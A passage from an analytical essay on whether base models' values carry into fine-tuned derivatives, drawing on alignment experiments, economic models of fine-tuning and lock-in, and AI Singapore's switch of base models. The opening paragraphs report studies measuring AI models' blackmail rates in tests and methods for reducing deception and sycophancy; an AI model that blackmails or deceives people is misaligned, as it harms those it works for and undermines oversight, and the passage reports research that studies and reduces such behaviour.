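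The team also tried to change what the model falls back on by training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, and then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Downstream developers could copy this approach if a supplier publishes the pretrained version of its model, but they would have to do the rest of the post-training themselves.

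All of these experiments come from one company, mostly on models older and smaller than its best, and they test for misconduct rather than opinions. Even so, Anthropic controls every stage of its models' training and still finds it difficult to shape their character. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer with a small dataset and a LoRA adapter will probably have at least as much trouble. But a bank's assistant mostly gets questions about banking, so a narrower change can be enough for its developer.

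Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, at a rental cost of a couple of dollars. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

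This may have generalised better than Anthropic's first attempt because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning one type of scenario. But the agents worked only on failures that public benchmarks already measure. This kind of search needs a score to improve, and few of the values a derivative might inherit have one.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, offer an economic model of the problem. A principal, such as an AI developer, can train an agent in some situations but not in others. The agent follows its training in the situations it covers and acts on its general disposition elsewhere. Training shifts that disposition only partly, because the agent compromises between its old disposition and the new one. The principal's best strategy is therefore to over-correct by training the agent to go further than the principal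 wants.

As a simplified example, suppose a model supports immigration 60% of the time, the developer wants 30%, and training moves the model's general disposition halfway towards the rate in the training examples. Examples that support immigration 30% of the time would leave the model at 45% on questions that the training didn't cover. Examples that never support it would bring the model to 30% on those questions, but the model would then never support immigration on the questions that the training did cover. The more questions the training covers, the more often the model would miss the developer's target.

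In Gao and Wolitzky's model, the gains from over-correcting disappear if the agent's disposition could take any form, because what the agent learns in one situation is then not a reliable guide to the next. Developers often don't know how a model's values are related, so over-correcting could exaggerate its answers on the topics they trained it on without improving its answers on others.

### Why most developers don't try

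Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the business relationship between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The two first agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to performance level $\alpha_0$, and the specialist decides whether to raise it to some higher level $\alpha_1$. The specialist's profit is

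$$U_D = (1-\delta)\, r(\alpha_1) - \phi_1(\alpha_1; \alpha_0)$$

Here $r$ is the revenue, $\delta$ is the generalist's share of it, and $\phi_1$ is the cost of the improvement.

Each specialist ends up in one of three roles. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it. If selling the unimproved model would already be profitable, the choice between contributing and free-riding comes down to whether a small improvement would pay for itself:

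$$(1-\delta)\, r'(\alpha_0) > \phi_1'(\alpha_0; \alpha_0)$$

The left side is the specialist's share of the extra revenue from a slight improvement, and the right side is its cost.

Revenue in this model depends only on performance, but it's easy to add values. Suppose a developer builds a legal assistant on a base model with a free licence, and so keeps all the revenue. Fine-tuning on contracts costs $4,000 and brings in $10,000 of extra sales, so the developer does it. Changing the model's stance on immigration would also cost $4,000 but bring in only $500, so the developer keeps the inherited stance. The developer is therefore a contributor on legal skill but a free-rider on values. If the supplier took 20% of the revenue, a $4,000 change would have to bring in more than $5,000 to be worth making.

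The game fits paid licences better than free downloads. If the supplier's share is zero, the formulas for the standard case predict that it will invest nothing in the model, but Alibaba keeps releasing Qwen models for free. It presumably benefits in ways the game leaves out, such as selling cloud computing. This weakens *Fine-Tuning Games* as an explanation of why open models exist, but it doesn't affect the specialist's side of the argument.

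Perplexity did pay to change a model's values when it made R1 1776, but it sells answers, and a customer who asks about Taiwan and gets a scripted reply can see at once that the product has failed. In the terms of the game, the restrictions had become a performance problem. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, R1 came close to the abilities of leading reasoning models at a much lower cost, so removing the censorship gave Perplexity a capable, inexpensive model it could use. Christian and colleagues needed dozens of prompts and a statistical comparison to detect a slight preference for "freedom" over "love", which a customer would never notice in a single answer.

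So the incentives probably do stop most developers from paying to change values that nobody measures, but developers can still change those values unintentionally. Anyone who fine-tunes Llama on WildChat to make it better at following instructions also makes it more neutral on immigration, whether or not they check. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in WildChat, as they did in Alpaca, so the developer replaces the base model's stances with ones that came from OpenAI, without having chosen them.

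How often developers replace inherited values depends on the data they train on. General chat data contains many opinions, while a set of mathematics problems contains almost no explicit ones.

Regulators could supply the missing incentive. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a similar game in which both companies also invest in safety. In this game, weak rules can backfire, and a regulator has less control if its rules cover only the generalist or only the specialists. Suitable standards for both can make the final product safer without making it perform worse, because each company can then rely on the other to do its part. To do the same for values, a regulator would need an agreed measure and target. Those are hard to agree on even for safety, and a government-set target for models' stances on immigration would be alarming in itself.

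### Why other experiments find that values persist

Fine-tuning on 69,000 conversations can transform a model's stance on immigration, yet other experiments find that a base model's leanings survive fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples. One reason for the difference is that the two kinds of study measure different quantities. Drift measures how far one model moves, whereas retention depends on the gap between models. Suppose Llama gives neutral answers 30% of the time and Qwen 40%, and fine-tuning on the same data raises both by 38 percentage points. Both models have changed a lot, but the ten-point gap remains, so retention is 100%. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments the gap probably narrowed, since both families moved towards the mix of stances in the same dataset, but the drift figures don't show by how much.

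The studies also look at different kinds of values. Immigration and abortion come up directly in chat data, so training has many chances to overwrite a model's stance on them. Very few examples are directly about power-seeking by AI or whether individual goals matter more than relationships, and differences between models on these topics partly survived training in *Alignment Pretraining* and in the reward models. But a value can fade even without contrary examples, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare experiment showed.

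The studies also used different training methods. Bhatia and colleagues retrained all the weights in every experiment, while Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA, so some of the apparent persistence could be due to LoRA. If so, the result would be more relevant to real derivatives, since most of Qwen's public ones are made in a similar way.

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study and compared two stages of post-training. Their results therefore don't conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' evidence that pretraining has more influence than instruction data, at least on cognitive biases.

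A model will therefore probably keep few of its inherited explicit stances when a developer retrains all the weights on a large set of general conversations, and much more of its inherited diffuse priorities when a developer trains a small adapter on narrow data. Most public derivatives of Qwen are probably closer to the second case. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on 5,000 customer-service conversations uses less than a tenth of the data needed to shift Llama's stance on immigration, and hardly any of those conversations mention immigration.

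## When do early choices become locked in, according to economics?

Most public derivatives probably keep much of what they inherit, so the spread of a base model's values depends on how many developers choose it and for how long. In the 1980s, economists developed a theory of when an early lead becomes permanent, using typewriters, railways and video recorders as examples. If a technology becomes more useful with each person who adopts it, the order in which people happen to choose can decide which technology wins. Economists still disagree about how often a worse technology wins this way.

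### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He introduced it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and later published a journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, choose whichever technology then offers them more, and keep it. Half of them are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on $n_A$ and $n_B$, the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology:

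| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopters | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-adopters | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

The numbers $r$ and $s$ are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. When they are positive, the technologies have increasing returns to adoption. An R-adopter will then give up A for B if B is far enough ahead:

$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

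Suppose two kinds of adopter choose between two technologies. Each kind values its favourite 10 points more than the other technology, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 points to its value. A lead of 10/0.5 = 20 adopters is then enough to cancel out the preference. While neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one, depending on who arrives next. Once a technology leads by 21, even people who favour the other one do better by choosing the leader. Each of them adds to the lead, so the other technology never gets another adopter.

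With a fair coin, it takes 21² = 441 tosses on average for either side to get 21 ahead. If it takes exactly that many, the winner has 231 adopters and the loser 210. That lead settles the market for good, even though a split of 52% to 48% still looks close.

The average wait for lock-in grows roughly with the square of the taste gap. If people preferred their favourite by 20 points instead of 10, one technology would need a lead of 41, which takes 1,681 adopters on average. Tastes also affect which technology wins. If A's fans prefer it by 10 points but B's fans prefer theirs by only 5, B's fans switch to A sooner, and A wins about 66% of the time.

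Accidents matter much less without increasing returns. Under what Arthur calls constant returns, earlier adopters don't make a technology more valuable to later ones, so everyone always picks their favourite. After 10,000 choices, one technology will typically be about 100 ahead, with a share of 50.5%.

With diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next. Hydroelectric power works this way, because builders use the best dam sites first. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.5 from a technology's payoff, a technology that gets more than 20 adopters ahead loses even the people who initially preferred it, so its lead can never exceed 21. The two technologies' shares therefore approach 50% each, whatever order the adopters arrive in.

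Under increasing returns, an observer who knows everyone's payoffs can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. A small subsidy can change the outcome before lock-in but has no effect afterward, because the leading technology's advantage keeps growing.

### When the better technology loses

In this example neither technology is better for everyone, so it doesn't matter much to the group as a whole which one wins. Arthur's 1989 article also has an example in which it does matter. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces it in *Path Dependence*. All adopters have the same tastes. A gives its first ten adopters a payoff of 10 each, the next ten 11 each, and so on. B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adopters. The first person chooses A, which gives the second even more reason to choose it, and everyone follows. After 100 adopters the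 payoffs from A total 1,450. They would have totaled 1,750 if everyone had chosen B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis responded by asking what the adopters know. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), they argue that people who could see the whole table would often find a way to reach B. If B has an owner, the owner can pay people to start using it and charge later adopters more. On Arthur's numbers this would be cheap. The owner would have to give the first ten adopters a little over 6 points each and the next ten a little over 3, or about 90 in total, and later adopters would gain far more than that. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but B's owner could afford larger ones because B creates more value. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, but the table adds up to 1,750.)

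This is a good objection when someone owns the better technology and knows it is better. It has less force for cases like the distance between railway rails, which nobody owned and whose later importance few people foresaw. Puffert finds that Arthur's assumptions fit that case well. Arthur concludes that foresight, in the form of rational expectations, can also strengthen the tendency to lock in. If buyers expect A to win, they will avoid B even while B has as many users.

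### Where increasing returns come from

Learning is one source of lock-in. Engineers improve a design by watching it in use, so the most popular design gets the most improvement. Puffert describes Robin Cowan's account of nuclear power, in which the United States rushed a reactor design from its submarines into civilian use during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice, although other designs might have become better with the same attention. Learning usually slows over time. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expected this for AI too, since a model's ten-millionth user improves its fine-tuning less than the first did.

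Complementary products can also help lock in an early choice. Video shops stocked more films for the type of recorder that more of their customers owned, which gave new buyers a reason to choose the same type. Network effects can also be direct, as with fax machines, which are useless to someone who knows nobody else with one. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed markets of this kind in the 1980s. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) draws on their work to argue that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to.

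Switching costs keep existing users from leaving, while the other sources attract people who haven't chosen yet. Nobody in Arthur's model ever switches, so a market can lock in without switching costs as long as newcomers keep joining the leader. If switching costs are high but popularity doesn't make a product more attractive, existing users stay while newcomers choose freely, and an early leader's share can keep shrinking.

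Switching costs and network effects often occur together. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed both and, according to Cantner and Vannuccini's *Innovation and Lock-in* (2016), concluded that neither is inherently a problem, but that policymakers should watch for coordination failures, in which users would all gain by switching together but each stays because the others do. Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this can happen even when everyone prefers the new technology, if nobody is sure that the others prefer it too.

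### The QWERTY keyboard

David's article made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and they hit the paper from below, so the typist couldn't see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, an arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout now called QWERTY.

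QWERTY had no commanding lead at first. David estimates that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon built typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

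David attributes this to touch typing, which was designed for Remington's layout from the start and spread from the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and people learned the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was becoming more expensive, while new typewriter designs made it cheap to change a machine's keyboard, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

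David also believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. August Dvorak had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the claim that QWERTY was inferior, finding "virtually no evidence" for it. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they describe how they eventually found the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. In the Navy's study, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28%.

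But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

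In the 1950s, Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration, and the results favored QWERTY. Ten typists switching to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then compared them with ten QWERTY typists of similar skill while both groups kept training, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Two later studies also found that typists switching to Dvorak took about 100 hours to roughly match their old speeds, though neither gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY.

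A keyboard layout could be somewhat better and still not be worth learning. If Dvorak's layout made people 5% faster, someone who types four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day and need roughly two working years to recover 100 hours of training. Someone who types one hour a day would need more than eight years. Employers had even less reason to pay for the training, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another company.

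### What survives of the argument

Puffert accepts that switching keyboards now would not be worthwhile, but thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis did not refute David's main historical argument. They showed that typists on rival keyboards also won contests, which undermines the popular story that a single contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard. But David's explanation relied on typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but presented no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites an estimate by Donald Norman, a design expert, that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most.

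David's later reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), argues that people who say the market chose the best option should have to show it, because standard theory gives no reason to presume so under network effects. Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this circular, because it assumes that markets always correct their mistakes. His argument about who should have to provide proof seems right in theory, but evidence that Dvorak's layout is much better is still missing.

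Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics of lock-in. In a 2009 experiment cited in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, no laboratory session can reproduce years of practice on a keyboard. The origin of the QWERTY layout is also disputed. Researchers quoted by Smithsonian Magazine argue that it developed from the advice of telegraph operators.

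So QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse technology, but better evidence that early events can determine which technology they adopt. The second claim is enough for studying how an attribute spreads.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because of a childhood whim. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people had or could have had the information to do better, but didn't use a workable arrangement that would have let them. They consider the first two common and the third very rare.

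They also use the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders to show that a head start can be fragile. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS was ahead within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax's lead had brought its owners few benefits by 1977 because the market for rented films developed later. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues which found that positive feedback did speed up the end of the contest, with manufacturers and shops backing VHS because others were doing so.

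Britain's coal wagons are a better candidate for the third degree. The railways kept using very small ones until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons, owned by the railways and running on suitable infrastructure, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the small wagons, and the rules required the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners. No railway could save much until most of the small wagons were gone, which happened only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

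This counts as third-degree only if changing the rules sooner would have cost less than it saved, which Scott didn't calculate. By that standard, almost any bad outcome can count as efficient if reform is difficult enough. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether a government should step in, but it is a poor measure of how much an early choice cost.

### How lock-in ends

A newcomer with no users can still win if it is good enough. Suppose it is better than the leader by $q$ points in itself, the leader is ahead by $D$ adopters, and each adopter adds $g$ points. A person with no prior preference will choose the newcomer if

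$$q > (1-c)\, g D$$

where $c$ is the share of the leader's popularity benefits that also works with the newcomer. If the leader is 100 ahead, each adopter adds 0.5 and nothing carries over, the newcomer has to be better by more than 50. If 90% carries over, it has to be better by more than 5. People who already use the leader would also have to cover the cost of switching.

Compatibility with the established product is as useful to a challenger as a huge improvement in quality. Reason points out that Microsoft's Windows replaced its predecessor, DOS, partly because people could keep much of their equipment, whereas switching to Apple's Macintosh meant throwing a lot of it out.

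Compatibility also makes lock-in less likely to begin with. If 90% of the benefits of each technology's popularity had carried over to the other in Arthur's example, each extra adopter would have given a technology an advantage of only 0.05 points. A technology would have needed a lead of more than 200 adopters to lock in, instead of 20, and lock-in would have taken about 40,000 adopters on average.

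Lock-in can also weaken when additional adopters stop making a technology more useful. If the benefit stops growing after 60 adopters, a leader with 100 has no more of an advantage over a newcomer than it had at 60, and no advantage over a rival that has reached 60. Arthur notes that competing technologies can then share a market. Cantner and Vannuccini reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which improvements to competing technologies can reverse one technology's dominance under certain conditions.

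Users sometimes switch standards together. North American railways had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s, but companies converted to a common one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Both networks stood to benefit from a common standard, but Spain's had grown large and expensive to convert before the benefits became obvious.

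### Attributes that nobody chose

People in Arthur's model choose only on payoffs, so an attribute that doesn't affect payoffs has no influence on which technology wins, but it spreads as far as the technology does. If every A machine is black, every B machine is green and nobody cares about colour, about half the machines adopted will be black under constant returns. Under increasing returns, almost all will be the same colour, and which colour depends on chance. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that people prefer that colour.

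David describes historical accidents similarly. The people who made the early choices may have had good reasons, but those reasons were unrelated to the issue that later turned out to matter.

Railway gauge is a good example of lock-in. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, and he kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team bidding to build the line had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Other railways copied Stephenson's line because it was the best model available, and new lines then had to match the ones they joined. More than half of the world's railways now use his gauge, although most engineers have preferred a broader one.

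The gauge has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock that first spread it. QWERTY has also outlasted its original equipment. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that it moved from typewriters to computers and then to smartphones, although computers and smartphones have no typebars to jam.

Not every attribute lasts this long. Sholes's typewriter also hid the text from the typist, and that feature spread with the machine, as the layout did. By the mid-1890s, American manufacturers were moving to machines that showed the text as the typist wrote it but kept the QWERTY keyboard. Every buyer could see the benefit of visible text, and typists didn't have to relearn anything, whereas a new layout would have made their skills useless.

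An attribute can outlast its technology only if the replacement acquires it. The replacement may need the attribute for compatibility, as with track gauge, or people may copy the old design or carry over old habits, as Stephenson did. The old and new technologies may also have got the attribute from the same source, in which case it would have spread even if a different technology had won.

The attribute also has to survive later changes. It usually will if those who could remove it would gain less than removal would cost them, even when other people would benefit a great deal. Suppose an attribute makes each of 1,000 users one point worse off, and the manufacturer could remove it at a cost of 200 points but recover only a tenth of the users' benefit through higher prices. The manufacturer would get back 100 points, less than the cost of removal, so the attribute stays even though removing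 it would be worth 1,000 points to the users.

Compatibility can make it easier for people to switch suppliers but harder for them to avoid a feature the suppliers share. Once Remington's rivals offered QWERTY, typists could use another company's machine without relearning how to type. But the same change removed the main alternatives to QWERTY.

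## Are developers locked in to the base models they use?

Developers don't seem to be locked in to any one family of open models. Two families have lost the lead since late 2023, and most of what a developer builds around one base model also works with another. Lock-in looks more likely with closed models, because the companies that sell them are starting to sell whole products that are harder to switch away from than the models inside them.

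### Three leading families in just over two years

In December 2023, 57% of new language-model derivatives started from a model by the French company Mistral. In Arthur's theory of lock-in, a lead that large could have become permanent, but Llama soon overtook Mistral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and by August Llama's share had reached its peak of 44%. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. It began to rise with Qwen2.5 that September and reached 69% by February 2026, when Llama's was down to 11%. These figures come from Lambert and Brand's monthly series.

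The lead changes even faster on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing a name in their code. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share of the text from these models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model made the top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, after Xiaomi's new model rose from zero to 27.2%. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited range of users and that its figures overrepresent models that have no online interface elsewhere.

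Qwen could have risen like this without any developer leaving Llama, because the market was growing so quickly. Total downloads of the models Lambert and Brand track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, so about five in six downloads happened in that year. If the monthly number of new derivatives grew fourfold between August 2024 and February 2026, Llama received as many at the end of that period as at the start, even though its share fell from 44% to 11%. Lock-in in Arthur's model requires the leader to draw new projects irresistibly, and the shares show that this isn't happening. The shares are much weaker evidence that existing users find it easy to leave.

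### Signs of inertia

Llama and Gemma each still account for about 10% of new derivatives, although Meta and Google released few new models. Habit and old tutorials may explain part of this. Researchers also have a good reason to use a model that others have studied, because it makes results comparable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare experiment, for instance, used Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, when the model was well over a year old.

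In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the most downloaded models, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 152.4 million downloads. Qwen2.5 7B has 133.8 million, more than twice as many as its successor, Qwen3 8B, and even Llama 2 is in the top ten. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, and automated software inflates them. They can't show how many developers are locked in, because an automated test that downloads Llama 2 every night looks the same in the counts as a company that still runs a product on Llama 2 since it can't afford to rebuild the product.

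Qwen's lead has grown across three generations, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Lock-in could explain this, but so could Alibaba continuing to release the best small models. A better test is whether developers stay with a leading family when its new generation disappoints them. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3. Llama's use on OpenRouter then collapsed and its downloads levelled off, even though thousands of developers had experience with it. Qwen's lead probably depends just as much on its next release.

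### What carries over to a new base model

A developer who switches base models can reuse its training data almost unchanged, because the data is text. At most, the developer has to convert the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. It can't reuse an adapter made with LoRA, because the adapter is a set of changes to one particular model's weights. Suppose a company spent $50,000 collecting examples and writing tests, and $4,000 training an adapter. If it moves to another model family, it has to spend the $4,000 again, plus the cost of checking the new model, but it can still use the examples and tests.

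The company would also need a new adapter if it moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Switching to another family often takes only a little more work than upgrading within the same one. Developers can therefore switch when a new generation comes out, since they would have to retrain anyway to upgrade.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes with the base model. Câmara compared how many tokens different tokenizers needed for translations of 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Vietnamese needed 4.33 times as many tokens as English with Mistral 7B's tokenizer, but 1.47 times as many with Qwen2.5's. If the two tokenizers split English into about the same number of tokens, a Vietnamese company that moved from Mistral to Qwen would need roughly a third as many tokens for the same text, and most services charge by the token. But Bengali needed 5.32 times as many tokens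 as English with Qwen2.5's tokenizer and 2.09 times as many with DeepSeek-V3's, so a Bengali company might have good reason to avoid Qwen.

For most developers, the tokenizer matters more when choosing a base model than when switching to another. The exception is a developer who has added new words to the tokenizer. The model has to learn what each added token means, and a different base model would have to learn it again.

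Most software for running models works with many families. The model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a derivative from Singapore's national AI programme, has instructions for Transformers, vLLM and several other general tools. The companies that repackage models also make switching easier by converting each popular new family into formats that people's existing programs can read. Switching can still break small things, even within a family. According to the sample code on the same card, Qwen3 let users turn off its reasoning with a short command in the prompt, but Qwen3.6 doesn't support this.

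Prompts usually need some rewriting when developers switch models, because they have tuned the prompts to one model's quirks. Tests carry over much better. A developer with a good set of tests can run it on five candidate models and see which does the job best, so writing those tests makes every later switch easier.

Switching base models can free a developer from some licence terms. Llama 3.1's licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to start its name with "Llama". A developer who moves to a base model with a permissive licence does not have to follow that rule for models built on the new base, but it still applies to those built on Llama 3.1.

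Some of what a developer's staff learn from working with one base model carries over to another. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes much of the skill in training models as a craft learned by trial and error. Someone who has learned to clean data or notice overfitting can do it with any model, but knowing which settings suit Gemma may be less useful with Qwen.

Some training methods do favour staying within a model family. Distillation from a larger model's token probabilities is simplest when teacher and student share a tokenizer. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, normally requires them to have the same architecture. AI Singapore used both methods for the model above, with a much larger Qwen model as the teacher. But these constraints don't completely prevent developers from switching families. Montalan (2026), a member of the team,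 reports that the team also distilled stronger models into a version based on Gemma.

Most of the benefits of a popular family carry over to its rivals. So $c$ is high in the formula for when a newcomer can win, and a new family doesn't have to be much better than the leader to attract developers.

### How Singapore changed base models

AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION is one of two model families in a national programme with a budget of S$70 million (about US$54 million), according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented this as a switch from Meta to Alibaba.

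AI Singapore did drop Meta's Llama, which isn't on the project's own list of base models for version 4. But it didn't switch entirely to Qwen. It had already been building on Google's Gemma alongside Llama, and it kept using Gemma after adopting Qwen.

| SEA-LION version | Released | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 |
| 4 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Apertus |
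| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 |
| 5 | November 2026 | Qwen, Nemotron, Gemma |

The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from a model catalogue, LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, the project's head of partnerships, calls the approach a "multi-architectural strategy" and says the team plans to expand it.

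The team chose each base model for mostly practical reasons. For version 3, William Tjhi of AI Singapore said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer handled the region's languages better than other models' did. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* explains that the team picked Gemma 3 for its long context, wide range of languages and ability to process images. The team found that the tokenizer needed no changes.

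Qwen's attractions included pretraining on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and technical support from Alibaba. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* adds that Qwen's tokenizer handles scripts such as Thai and Burmese better. AI Singapore's partners have praised the tokenizers of both Gemma and Qwen, so tokenization alone probably didn't determine the choice of base model.

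The Qwen version ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages that AI Singapore runs itself. The improvement over Gemma was probably modest, since three months earlier AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) had described the Gemma version as excelling among open models of that size. Google DeepMind puts the Gemma version fourth of 55 models overall but first for Tamil and Filipino. Each base model seems to suit some languages better than others, which is a good reason to use several.

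AI Singapore could release the Qwen version so soon after the Gemma one because much of its work doesn't depend on the base model. By late 2025 it had released over a trillion tokens of regional text and its own benchmarks, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. But a team moving from Gemma to Qwen would have to repeat at least part of the engineering. Google's engineers had adapted Nvidia's training software to Gemma 3 and nearly doubled the speed of each training step.

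The computing for the switch was cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Computer Weekly reports that the Qwen version was trained on over 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 1.9 × 10²² operations. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the job would take about 13,000 chip-hours and cost around $33,000 at $2.49 an hour. This is only a rough estimate for one successful run. It leaves out failed experiments, data collection and salaries, which probably cost far more.

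IMDA's official account, *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, says SEA-LION builds on leading open models, "inheriting their strengths". It probably inherits many of their values too. The model card for version 4.5, which is based on Qwen, says AI Singapore trained it only by distillation and merging, and that it "has not been aligned for safety". Alibaba made both its base model and the teacher model it was distilled from, so any stance that the project's own data doesn't change is likely to be Alibaba's.

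AI Singapore has also built a separate model, SEA-Guard, to detect content that is harmful by Southeast Asian standards. A filter like this can work with any base model, so the project can keep some of its own standards when it changes supplier. But it can only catch unsafe content, so it wouldn't change which way a model leans on an issue like immigration.

### Pretraining a national model instead

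Swiss public institutions pretrained Apertus from scratch, which costs more than fine-tuning an existing model but let them choose the text it learned from. Since values from pretraining usually last longest, this gives a country more control over its model's values than fine-tuning does.

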